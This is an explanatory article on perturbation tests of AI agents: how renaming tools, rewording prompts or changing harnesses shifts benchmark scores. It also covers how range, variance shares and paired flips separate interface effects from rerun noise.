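# Perturbation tests of how far AI agents rely on prompt templates, harnesses and observation formats

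## What is an agent's interface, and what would it mean to rely on it?

A language-model agent is a large language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files or clicking through a website. The model itself only turns text, and often images, into more text. It acts through a surrounding layer of instructions, tool definitions, observations and control code, which developers can build in many ways for the same task. A perturbation test changes this layer, keeps the task the same, and measures how much the agent's score changes. Researchers run such tests because an agent that does well in one set-up may have learned the task only in the form in which it always appeared.

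### The agent loop

Nearly all agents run some version of the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. A program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message to the user or a request to call a tool, for example to run `ls` and report the output. If it returns a tool call, the program parses it, executes the action, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model returns a message to the user. One user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

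*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model has no memory across steps beyond what the surrounding software puts back into the next prompt. In Codex, each prompt within a request begins with the entire previous prompt, unaltered, which lets the server reuse earlier computation. The same instructions and tool definitions therefore appear near the start of every call in that request.

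The *harness* is everything around the model that turns it into an agent: the system prompt, tools, observations, context management and execution loop. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a harness, and divide the harness into six parts. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) list eight parts and note that the term has no settled definition. Many papers call the harness a "scaffold", but a few use that word only for what developers assemble before a run starts. Gertler and colleagues reject this distinction because the harness keeps reassembling the same material during the run.

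An agent's interface consists of the input the model receives and the form its output must take.

The *system prompt* is the block of standing instructions at the start. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) builds its system prompt from modules: a persona, stored memory, guidance on each tool, facts about the environment, rules of behaviour and specialised skills. A *prompt template* is the fixed wording and layout into which the harness inserts task text, tool definitions and history. Codex uses a small template to describe the user's machine. A pair of fixed tags encloses the working directory and the name of the command shell, and only those values differ between users.

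A *tool schema* declares the tools that the agent may call. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software, each declaration has a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the expected arguments. Codex's main tool is called `shell` and has a one-line description, a required argument `command`, and optional arguments for the working directory and the time limit. All of this is text in the prompt, and a developer could have used `terminal` for `shell` and `cmd` for `command` without changing what the tool does.

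An *observation format* is the form in which the model receives the state of the environment, such as terminal output or a screenshot. *Context management* determines how much of the history stays in the prompt. When a conversation exceeds a set number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes), Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it, which is called compaction. The *workflow*, which *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) lists as "orchestration logic", determines, for instance, whether one model works through the task in a single loop or hands parts of it to subagents.

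### One button in several forms

Suppose an agent has filled in a web form and only has to press the "Submit" button. Playwright, a browser-automation tool, offers language models browser tools through the Model Context Protocol, and its documentation shows that this step can take many forms. The element reference below comes from Playwright's *Interaction* page, but the coordinates are made up.

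| Part of the interface | The same step |
|---|---|
| Observation as a screenshot | An image of the page, with a rectangle bearing the word "Submit" |
| Observation as HTML | `<button>Submit</button>` |
| Observation as an accessibility tree | `- button "Submit" [ref=e12]` |
| Action by element reference | `browser_click { ref: "e12" }` |
| Action by coordinates | `browser_mouse_click_xy { x: 640, y: 412 }` |

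An *accessibility tree* is a structured text list of interface elements with their roles and labels. Browsers and operating systems produce it for assistive software such as screen readers. Playwright adds a reference to each element, here `e12`, and the model only has to copy that reference into its call. The reference is valid only for the current snapshot and lapses when the page changes. To press the same button by coordinates, which Playwright's *Vision Mode* allows, the model must locate the button in an image and output a position in pixels.

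The interface can also change in smaller ways. The argument of `browser_click` is named `ref` on the *Interaction* page but `target` on Playwright's *Snapshots* page, where it also accepts other kinds of locator. An agent that had memorized the call from one version would send the other an argument that its schema does not declare. A developer could also rename the tool `press`, or combine clicking, typing and scrolling into a single `browser` tool with an argument for the kind of action. None of these changes would affect the form, the button or the test of whether the form went through.

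Longer tasks leave more room for variation. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) isolates three choices on a benchmark of customer-service tasks: whether a company rule appears in the system prompt or beside the tool it governs, whether the agent finds a record with one combined lookup or a chain of three, and whether the tool list contains every change of state or only those currently allowed. The study treats all three as keeping the task's meaning fixed, but they differ in what they change for the model. Moving a rule leaves it with the same text, while a list restricted to allowed actions gives it information it would otherwise have to work out, and three lookups give it three chances to make a mistake. The same caution applies to the button, since some page elements appear in a screenshot but not in the accessibility tree. A comparison between formats means little until someone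 has checked what each one leaves out.

### How training can make an interface a constant

Developers usually train an agent on many tasks but few interfaces. The agent may practise on thousands of online forms and shops, while the clicking tool is always named `click`, comes second in the tool list, and takes the same arguments.

The consequence is easiest to see in a simplified version of the notation that Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, use. At step $t$ the agent draws its action from a policy

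$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid P, I, O_{\le t}),$$

where $P$ is the task prompt, $I$ the interface specification, $O_{\le t}$ the observations so far and $\theta$ the model's parameters. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the expected reward $r$. If every training run uses one interface $I_0$, the quantity that training raises is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r \mid I = I_0 \,\right].$$

Two policies that behave identically when $I = I_0$ earn the same $J$, however they would behave under another interface $I_1$, because $I_1$ does not appear in the expression for $J$.

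One of these policies might read the tool descriptions, find the tool that presses an element and output its name. The other might output `click` whenever something needs pressing. Under $I_0$, both output `click` and submit the form. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, make this argument about reinforcement learning that rewards correct tool calls. They treat it as a case of shortcut learning, in which a model picks up a cue that happens to go with the right answer in its training data. Imitation has the same problem. In trajectory fine-tuning, a model learns to copy a stronger model's recorded runs, which contain the exact action names of the training interface. Gu and colleagues therefore separate two ways in which such training can raise a score. The agent may learn what the tools do, or it may learn to reproduce patterns tied to their surface form.

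Ordinary testing does not reveal whether an agent relies on its interface. Developers can check for memorised answers by scoring the agent on held-back tasks, but those tasks normally arrive through the same interface as the others. Tajdini and colleagues note that a policy that depends on familiar names can succeed on new tasks as long as the names do not change.

This argument shows only that the two policies are equally good under the training objective $J$, which doesn't determine which of them a real model will end up closer to. Before agent training, models are trained on enormous amounts of text in which people press, click, tap and select things, and this may well be enough for many of them to follow a renamed tool's description. Experiments are needed to test whether they do.

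### Structural reliance and two things that resemble it

An agent shows *structural reliance* when its performance depends on features of the interface that the task does not require. For example, pressing "Submit" requires some way to identify the button and press it, but the tool does not have to be called `click`.

Gu and colleagues found agents whose behaviour closely fits the definition. In WebShop, a simulated online store, they renamed the action `click` to `press` without changing its effect. Although the interface listed `find` and `press` as the only valid actions, an agent fine-tuned on recorded runs kept sending `click`. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, they changed "go to" to "navigate to", and the trained agent kept sending "go to" even after repeated messages that the action was invalid.

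Reliance on an interface is easy to confuse with lack of skill. An agent that cannot compare products will do badly in WebShop whatever the actions are called, so a low score alone doesn't show whether it relies on their names. Researchers can measure skill by an agent's score, and reliance by how much that score changes when the interface changes. An agent can score higher than another on the original interface and still rely on it more. In WebShop, the middle-sized of three AgentLM models, which other researchers had fine-tuned on recorded agent runs, originally scored 61.2, while GPT-3.5 scored 46. When Gu and colleagues replaced the action names with synonyms, the AgentLM model fell to 4.44 and GPT-3.5 rose to 56.4.

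Drops in score are also hard to interpret for weak agents, because their scores can't fall far. The smallest AgentLM model scored 5 in ALFWorld and then 0 under both sets of new names. It lost its entire score, though the drop is small compared with one of 57 points, and the result doesn't show whether a more capable version would have kept its score.

The benefit of a helpful harness can also be mistaken for reliance. Some harnesses raise scores because they give the model more to work with, such as an extra search tool, a test that checks its answer or a second attempt after a failure. Zhang and colleagues report that adding a single search subagent, with everything else unchanged, raised several models' scores on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, by 2.1 to 2.2 points. Gertler and colleagues cite a larger difference, in a comparison where one model received the same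 request for a computer game under two harnesses. As a single agent, it took 20 minutes, cost $9 and produced a broken game. Under a fuller harness with several agents, it took 6 hours, cost $200 and produced a working game. Removing the fuller harness would lower the score because the agent would lose time and checks that helped it do the task. A fall in score counts as structural reliance only if the change behind it leaves the agent with the same information, possible actions and budget of time and attempts.

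This is hard to do when swapping one whole harness for another, because harnesses tend to differ in many ways at once, some useful and some arbitrary. Renaming a tool isolates a single change much better, but it tests much less of the interface.

### The basic test

To test how far an agent relies on its interface, a researcher runs the agent on a set of tasks through the original interface and records the score, then changes one thing about the interface and runs the same tasks again with the same scorer. The change mattered if the score drops by more than it varies between repeated runs with the same interface.

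An agent's score may fall under a new interface because that interface is harder for any agent, so studies usually include a comparison group. Gu and colleagues also tested their rewritten interfaces on agents without the fine-tuning under study. Across 16 environments, those agents mostly showed small or mixed changes, with some gains, which suggests that the rewriting had not made the tasks harder in general. The results are less clear in single environments. When the researchers replaced WebShop's action names with meaningless symbols but kept the descriptions, GPT-5-mini's score dropped from 36.2 to 1.25, whereas with synonyms it was 34.2. The AgentLM model's fall to 3.08 under symbols is therefore weaker evidence of reliance than its fall under synonyms, where every comparison model stayed near or above its original score. Still, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini coped reasonably well with the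 symbols, so the symbols did not make the task impossible.

From a change in score, readers might infer something about the model, such as that it selects tools by name and not by description, or that it handles trees of text but not images. They might also infer something about the training data, which outsiders can seldom inspect for a commercial model. Gertler and colleagues note that developers post-train models with particular harnesses. If an agent does well with one tool schema and badly with every other, readers might conclude that its training contained few other schemas. They might then treat the pattern of scores as a measure of *structural variety*, meaning how many different interfaces the training set contained, how evenly they occurred and in what combinations.

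That inference goes from an agent's behaviour back to its training history, and different histories can produce the same behaviour. An agent trained through a single interface might keep its score under all the others because it could already follow a description of an interface, while an agent trained through twenty might fail on the twenty-first. Tajdini and colleagues expect such failure on new interfaces when training scores each interface separately. They think this training widens the agent's dependence from one interface to the set seen in training, and leaves it exposed to any new kind of change.

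## How is a perturbation test run, and how is the spread calculated?

Researchers developed the method on plain question answering, where the interface is little more than the layout of the prompt. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, which gives a model the same questions in many layouts and reports the gap between its best and worst accuracy. Tests on agents follow the same plan, but an agent's interface has more parts to vary and its results are harder to score.

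### Origins in prompt formatting

FormatSpread treats a prompt as a series of fields, such as `Passage: <text>` followed by `Answer: <text>`. It can change the separator after a field's name, the spacing between fields, the capitalisation and the numbering of lists, but it keeps the names so that the meaning doesn't shift. For each of 53 tasks, Sclar and colleagues drew ten formats at random and kept the questions and worked examples fixed. The spread is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. In one task, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. The spread persisted with larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning.

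Testing every format in full would take a lot of compute, so FormatSpread uses half its budget to search for the best format and half to search for the worst. It tries formats on small batches of questions and returns most often to the promising ones. Over 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median range of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2. Scores under a given format correlated only weakly between models, so a benchmark with one fixed format can favour a model by accident.

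In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) made a similar case about wording. Most benchmarks at the time had a single instruction per task. Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions, checked the paraphrases by hand, and tested 20 models on 39 tasks. When they changed "excludes" to "lacks" in instructions to write a word without a certain letter, Flan-T5-large lost 28 points on average and the larger Flan-T5-XL gained 46. For 15 of 25 tasks, they found two valid paraphrases that produced mostly opposite model rankings.

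They concluded that evaluators should use many prompts and summarize the scores in a way that fits their purpose. A developer who will build one fixed template into a product needs the maximum score, while the maker of a general model should report the average. The two scores can differ widely. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B-Instruct scored 0.74 with its best instruction and 0.17 on average.

Newer models still show the effect, but it depends more on the kind of change. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful word-level change, such as adding typos, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3. The open-weight models lost 7.1 to 9.4 points. Padding the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points, but Opus's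 by only 1.9 and GPT-5's by 0.8.

In *The Format Tax* (2026), requiring structured output similarly worsened reasoning and writing in every open-weight model tested, while recent closed models showed little or no decline. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) attributes the closed models' results to tests that were too easy. It points to AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, where Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points when it had to follow a format. The paper also cites a causal analysis that found output format had no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios, so the size of the effect remains disputed.

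### Choosing the variants and checking them

A researcher first chooses one factor to vary, such as the tool names, and keeps the rest of the interface fixed, because changes made together can compound each other. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to prompts for Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell by up to about 45%, and the effect of a pair could depend on the order in which the changes were applied.

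The researcher then selects a set of variants that a developer might plausibly have written. Drawing them at random from a list or grammar, as FormatSpread does, keeps the researcher from favoring variants that happen to look dramatic.

Each variant must leave the task unchanged. Romanou and colleagues required every prompt variant to keep the same correct answer and all the information needed to find it. They used a language model as judge, with human annotators for the riskiest changes, and found that 99.8% of the cases they checked kept all crucial information.

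In *perturber*, Tran (2026) measures how well each kind of change preserves meaning. The perturber service applies one change to a text per call, from a catalogue of 68 changes in 11 families. Its rule-based changes always give the same output for the same text, settings and seed (a number that fixes a program's random choices), so two studies can use exactly the same edit. Tran had Llama-3.3-70B judge whether the original and altered texts in each of 313 pairs had the same meaning, three times per pair. Because a judge might approve texts just because they are nearly identical, Tran also calculated the edit distance, which measures how many characters a change affects.

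Formatting, padding and normalisation (such as swapping straight quotation marks for curly ones) preserved the meaning in every judged case. Word-level edits did so in 74% of cases. On average, changes meant to preserve meaning did so 67% of the time, compared with 15% for control changes meant to alter the content. But Tran used only six source texts, so these rates are better evidence about whether the method works than about any single edit.

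The judge also gave low marks to rewritten JSON Schemas, the format in which tools commonly declare their arguments, although reordering a schema's properties does not change which inputs it accepts. A program that compares the accepted inputs would check tool schemas better than a judge of meaning. Researchers testing agents must also make sure that every needed action is still possible after the change. They can translate a successful run into the new tool names, replay it, and check whether it reaches the same final state.

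### Running and scoring

The researcher runs every variant on the same tasks, with the same starting state and the same limits on steps and tokens. Each combination of variant and task is repeated with several seeds, or with several fresh runs if the model's provider doesn't let users set the seed.

The scorer should check what the agent achieved, for example whether the right order is in the shop's database. A scorer that searched the transcript for `click` would fail every run in which that tool was renamed, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the agent couldn't adapt to the new name.

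This mistake accounts for some of the early results on prompts. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models with 12 templates in *Flaw or Artifact?*. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates when they scored the answer option the model gave the highest probability. When a language model judged the written answers instead, it was 0.5 points. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found in 140,000 answers from four models that differences in accuracy between formats depended strongly on how often a program could parse the answer. For an agent, a call that the harness can't parse is a real failure, but such calls are worth counting separately because they show trouble with syntax rather than with the task.

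Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, changed the harness and the scorer separately to isolate each one's contribution. In their ComtradeBench, an agent downloads trade records page by page from a simulated service that returns errors and duplicates, then cleans and submits them. The production harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and assembled the submission itself, leaving the model almost nothing to decide. The original scorer checked the submission's format and the agent's own account of its work, and it gave invented records the same score as correct ones, 0.987.

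They then ran seven models on one task, five times each, under the production harness and under a slim one that left these decisions to the model. They scored every run twice: with the original scorer, and by comparing the submission with the true records. The comparison gives an F1 score, which is 1 only if the agent submitted all the correct records and no others. Four of the models show the pattern:

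| Model | Production harness, original scorer | Production harness, true records | Slim harness, original scorer | Slim harness, true records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Under the production harness, all seven models submitted identical data, so a better scorer alone could not separate them. Under the slim harness, comparing the submitted data with the true records gave scores ranging from 0 to 1. The original scorer overstated the effect of the harness on GPT-5, whose score fell by 0.219 even though it submitted perfect data under both harnesses. It understated the effect on Llama, which went from perfect data to no correct data but lost only 0.464. Because the slim harness gives the model more work, these drops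 measure how much the production harness had been helping, not structural reliance.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher tests an agent on 100 tasks under four interfaces, three times each. The invented numbers below are tasks solved.

| Interface | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native tool names | 63 | 60 | 57 | 60 |
| Synonyms for the names | 57 | 63 | 60 | 60 |
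| Reordered tool list | 61 | 55 | 58 | 58 |
| One combined tool | 47 | 53 | 50 | 50 |

Let $S_k$ be the average score under interface $k$, $K$ the number of interfaces, $\bar S$ the mean of the $S_k$ (here 57), and $S_0$ the score under the native interface.

The range is the best average minus the worst:

$$\max_k S_k - \min_k S_k = 60 - 50 = 10.$$

It tells a user how far the choice among these interfaces can move the score, but it depends on only two of them. The standard deviation uses all four and describes how far a typical interface lies from the mean:

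$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (S_k-\bar S)^2} = \sqrt{\frac{9+9+1+49}{3}} \approx 4.8.$$

The mean drop gives the average cost of leaving the native interface:

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq 0}(S_0-S_k) = \frac{0+2+10}{3} = 4.$$

This measure is the closest to structural reliance, provided that the swaps preserve information. To use it, the researcher must know which interface is native, which outsiders can often only assume for commercial coding models. Gains under some interfaces can also cancel losses under others, so it helps to report each difference separately too.

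### How much of a range is noise?

The four averages would differ somewhat even if the interface had no effect. In the example, runs with the same interface have a standard deviation of 3 tasks. An average of three runs therefore has a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$. The more such averages a researcher collects, the further apart the luckiest and unluckiest will be. If the noise is roughly normal, the expected ranges with no interface effect at all are:

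| Interfaces tried | Expected range, one run each | Expected range, three runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 6.5 |

With 20 interfaces and one run each, an agent unaffected by the interface would typically show a range of 11 points. Ranges from studies with different numbers of interfaces or runs per interface can't be compared directly.

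A larger sample also widens the range legitimately, because it is more likely to include an interface that really is bad for the agent. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would add at least 5 points to the range in about 17% of tasks. They scored by ranking the answer options by probability, without randomly sampling answers, so rerun noise should explain little of that growth.

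To find the noise floor directly, the researcher can run the native interface twelve times, divide the runs into four groups of three, and calculate the range as if each group were a different interface. In the example, this would give about 3.6 on average, well below the observed 10. It is tempting to subtract one from the other and report 6.4, but ranges don't add up in this way, since the interface with the worst luck need not be the one with the worst real effect. Variances of independent sources do add up, so the subtraction belongs there. With $R$ runs per interface and a variance of $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{run}} = 9$ between runs,

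$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{interface}} = s^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} = 22.7 - \frac{9}{3} = 19.7,$$

which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.4 points between interfaces after removing the noise. If the result is negative, the test has detected no interface effect.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested three models on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks that scores the final state of a database. They used the four harnesses that come with the benchmark, and one model's score varied by as much as 0.267 between them. Each combination of model and harness had only 15 tasks, run once each, so this is a difference of four tasks. If the model had a 50% chance of passing each task, chance alone would produce an average range of about 0.27 across four harnesses. Real tasks are seldom that uncertain, so the true noise was probably lower. The researchers describe the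 noise as similar in magnitude to the effect, and they found no statistically significant differences between harnesses.

### Equal averages, different tasks

Changing the names can affect individual tasks even when the average stays the same. In the example, the agent solves 60 tasks on average with native names and also with synonyms. Suppose that it always solves 36 of the tasks with either set of names, never solves 16, and has an even chance of solving each of another 36. Of the remaining 12, it always solves six with native names but never with synonyms, and the reverse is true for the other six. The average with either set of names is then 36 + 18 + 6 = 60.

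The rate of *paired flips* reveals the difference. It is the share of tasks that the agent solves under one interface and fails under the other:

$$F_{AB} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[Y_{iA}\neq Y_{iB}\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks and $Y_{iA}$ is 1 if the agent solves task $i$ under interface $A$ and 0 if it fails. Comparing one run of each, the 12 name-dependent tasks flip every time and about half of the 36 even-chance tasks flip by luck, so the expected rate is 30%.

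Flips have a noise floor too. Two runs with the same names would differ on about 18 tasks, so only the other 12 flips come from the names. In general, if the agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ under one interface and $q_i$ under the other, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{flips}] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \sum_i q_i(1-q_i) + \sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2.$$

The first two sums are rerun noise, here 9 + 9, and the last is the effect of the interface, here 12.

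Real models show this pattern. Tran replaced words with ones that people often confuse with them, such as "there" for "their", and found that average accuracy hardly moved while about fifty answers changed in each model. Hua and colleagues found a standard deviation of only 0.5 points for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. In a sample of 50 questions, human annotators gave the same verdict under all 12 templates for 86%. For the other 14%, the verdict changed at least once, even though the model's outputs were deterministic. Hua and colleagues regard this agreement as evidence that templates matter little. It supports that view for average scores, but someone who relies on a particular answer may care about the questions that changed.

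Pairing also makes differences in the average easier to detect. Suppose the combined tool makes the agent fail ten tasks it always solves with native names, and changes nothing else. If the researcher treats one run under each condition as separate samples of 100 tasks, the standard error of the 10-point difference is 7.0 points. Comparing the runs task by task reduces it to 5.2 points, because most tasks have the same outcome both times.

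Three runs per interface bring it down to 3.9, but more runs cannot bring it below 3.0. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains this limit by separating prediction noise, which varies between reruns of the same questions, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. A different 100 tasks might include more or fewer on which the combined tool hurts performance, and only a larger set of tasks reduces that uncertainty.

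McNemar's test, which Sclar and colleagues used to compare models, checks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other. It suits the combined tool, where losses exceed gains. It would detect no effect from synonyms, because about 15 tasks flip each way.

### Shares of variance

A researcher can also divide the variation in all the individual outcomes among its sources. For one agent,

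$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{task}} + V_{\text{interface}} + V_{\text{task}\times\text{interface}} + V_{\text{residual}},$$

and each share is one of these terms divided by the total. $V_{\text{interface}}$ covers changes in the average score, $V_{\text{task}\times\text{interface}}$ covers interfaces that help on some tasks and hurt on others, and $V_{\text{residual}}$ is the variation between reruns. With several models, $V_{\text{model}}$ and the combinations of model with task and interface join the sum.

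If the averages in the table are the invented agent's true rates, and the reordered list spoils two of the same ten tasks as the combined tool, then differences between tasks account for 46% of the variance, reruns for 37%, and the combination of task and interface for 17%. The interface's effect on the average accounts for less than 1%, even though the range is 10 points. This share is small because each outcome is either 0 or 1, and a shift of a few points in the average is small compared with that difference. The choice of interface can therefore matter to someone comparing scores even when its variance share is low, and the same is true of the shares that researchers report for coding harnesses.

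Romanou and colleagues divided the variance into only two parts, differences between questions and differences across prompts for the same question. The prompt part was roughly half of the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They ran each prompt once, so they describe this part as an upper bound that may include rerun noise. How much such a bound can overstate the true share depends on how random the answers are. For the invented agent, the same calculation on single runs would attribute about 45% of the variance to the interface, when only 17% comes from it.

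On τ-bench, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues attributed 2.9% of the variance to the harness and 0.8% to the model, and concluded that the harness mattered more within their set of runs. They caution that only the order of these two shares is meaningful. Even the order is uncertain, because with 180 unrelated outcomes, chance alone would give a factor with four levels about 1.7% of the variance and a factor with three levels about 1.1%.

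## Do agents fail when prompts are reworded or tools are renamed?

Rewording is the mildest change to an agent's interface, since the agent keeps the same tools and needs the same number of calls. Recent large models score only slightly lower when a tool gets a new name that still describes it, but some small models lose more than a third of their score when a few names are misspelled. Many other losses in robustness studies come from edits that also remove or falsify something the agent needs, so they are weak evidence that agents rely on the interface's structure.

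### Misspelled, meaningless and shuffled names

*RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this kind, built from 105 user requests and 568 tools. Each tool has a name, a short description and a list of parameters with their own descriptions. The researchers altered the names at several levels of noise, then checked whether the agent's first call named the right tool, included the right parameters and gave them the right values.

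The table shows the percentage of times models and people chose the right tool. The Llama scores come from *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, in which Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) reran the test on four small models.

| Level | Edit | Is the needed information still there? | GPT-4 | Llama3.1-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | Yes | 80.0 | 58.1 | 88.6 |
| Slight | Characters added, dropped or replaced | Yes | 77.1 | 37.1 | 88.6 |
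| Medium | Names reversed or replaced with random strings | Yes, in the descriptions | 84.3 | 31.9 | 88.6 |
| Heavy | Tool names shuffled, or parameters added or shuffled | Partly; names mislead, and some calls need an extra argument | 60.0 | 48.6 | 85.7 |
| Union | One edit to tool names and one to parameters, from any level | Depends on the edits | 58.1 | 46.7 | 85.7 |

At the Slight, Medium and Heavy levels, half of the cases alter tool names and the other half parameters. Slight and Medium edits preserve the information, because the description still explains what the tool does and the agent only has to copy the new name. Half of the Heavy cases randomly swap names between tools, so a tool's name may contradict its description. People still chose the right tool about 86% of the time, so the descriptions were enough for a reader who trusted them over the names.

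With 105 cases, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 4 points. GPT-4's scores at the Slight and Medium levels are therefore not clearly different from its clean score, but its drops at Heavy and Union are too large to be chance. GPT-4 could use a tool with a meaningless name, but it did much worse when names pointed to the wrong tool or the parameters changed.

GPT-3.5 scored 75.2% with clean tool names, 69.5% with reversed or random ones, and 59.0% with misspelled ones. Ye and colleagues think the GPT models' ability to correct noise lowers their scores on misspelled names. A model that reads `Get_Wether` may write `Get_Weather`, which is no longer on the list of tools.

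The small models lost far more. Llama3.1-8B dropped 21 points with misspelled names and 26 with reversed or random ones, although every description was intact. Under the Slight edits, Llama3.2-3B lost 21 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 16. The effect of a misspelled tool name is probably larger than these averages, because Ye and colleagues found that noise in parameters hardly affected the choice of tool. If that also holds for Llama3.1-8B, nearly all of its 21-point loss comes from the half of the cases with altered tool names, and the loss in those cases would be about 42 points.

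These scores partly reflect the models' trouble with the output format. When Lee and colleagues forced the output into the required format and allowed only listed tool names, the score without the edits rose from 49.5% to 78.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.4% to 65.7% for Qwen2.5-3B. Without these constraints, Qwen2.5-3B's score was too low to fall much further under the edits.

### Names that a model would choose itself

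Lee and colleagues noticed that small models often call plausible tools that do not exist. They suspect that these models use naming conventions learned in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Their method, PA-Tool, therefore renames the tools to suit the model, without changing the model itself.

PA-Tool gives the model a tool's description and asks it to propose a name, 32 times, with some randomness in the sampling. It then scores each proposal $s_i$ by counting how many of the others closely resemble it:

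$$\phi(s_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\left[\, d(s_i, s_j) \le 0.2\,\ell_{\max} \right],$$

where $d$ is the number of single-character edits that turn one name into the other and $\ell_{\max}$ is the length of the longest proposal. If the longest has 15 characters, names within three edits of each other count as similar, so `ascii_convert` would support `ascii_converter`. The proposal with the highest count becomes the new name. PA-Tool names the parameters in the same way and leaves all descriptions unchanged.

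The count measures what Lee and colleagues call peakedness, an idea they took from methods for detecting whether a model was trained on test data. They reason that if a model keeps producing nearly the same name, that name probably appeared often in its training data. To check this, they trained four models repeatedly on a set of tool schemas, and peakedness rose with exposure, by up to 25.8%.

With PA-Tool's names, Llama3.1-8B chose the right tool in 68.6% of RoTBench cases, 10.5 points more than with the original clean names. PA-Tool doesn't use the original names, so it produces the same new ones however badly the originals are garbled. This recovers the whole loss from misspelling. On MetaTool, another test of tool selection, Llama3.1-8B called non-existent tools 80% less often with PA-Tool's names.

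Larger models gained less. On RoTBench's 105 clean cases, GPT-4.1-mini rose from 79.1% to 82.9% (four cases) and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 82.9% to 84.8% (two cases), while Llama3.3-70B fell from 75.2% to 74.3% (one case). Gains in task completion were also small. On τ-bench's shopping tasks, Llama3.1-8B's success rate rose from 9.7% to 11.1%.

It's less clear that familiarity explains the gains. PA-Tool derives each name from the tool's description, so its names may just be more informative. In MetaTool, it replaced `Figlet` with `ascii_converter` and `universal` with `web_analyzer`. Human annotators found the new name easier to understand in 52% of comparisons and the old one in 10%. When Llama3.1-8B had to distinguish similar tools, names chosen by another model or by people helped almost as much as names it chose itself. It scored 61.5% with the original names, 70.4% with its own, 69.6% with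 Qwen2.5-7B's and 69.3% with people's.

### Recent models and readable names

The most direct evidence for newer models comes from *ToolRobustBench*, by Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026). They wrote 40 small tools that run locally and always return the same output for the same arguments, which avoids the fluctuations of live services. They tested seven models on 48 tasks that use a sample of 16 of them, with one call per task.

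They altered the tasks in four ways, which they call families. One family changes the tool interface: it renames tools, makes their descriptions vaguer, or makes neighbouring tools look more alike. The other three change the user's request, the tool's output, and the signals from the running system, such as timeouts. Each edit comes in a light, medium and heavy version. These are the success rates for the tool-interface family:

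| Model | Clean | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.931 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.903 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.924 | 0.854 |
| Qwen-Plus | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.847 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.903 | 0.819 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.958 | 0.986 | 0.875 | 0.806 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.840 | 0.729 |

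Light edits preserve the most information. A typical one replaces a tool's name with another readable name, and no model lost more than about 2 points under light edits. Heavier edits remove cues by design, since Zheng and colleagues rank their edits partly by how much information each one degrades. A heavy edit may replace a tool's name with an internal code and make other changes as well. The losses of 7 to 27 points under heavy edits therefore reflect both sensitivity to wording and a harder task.

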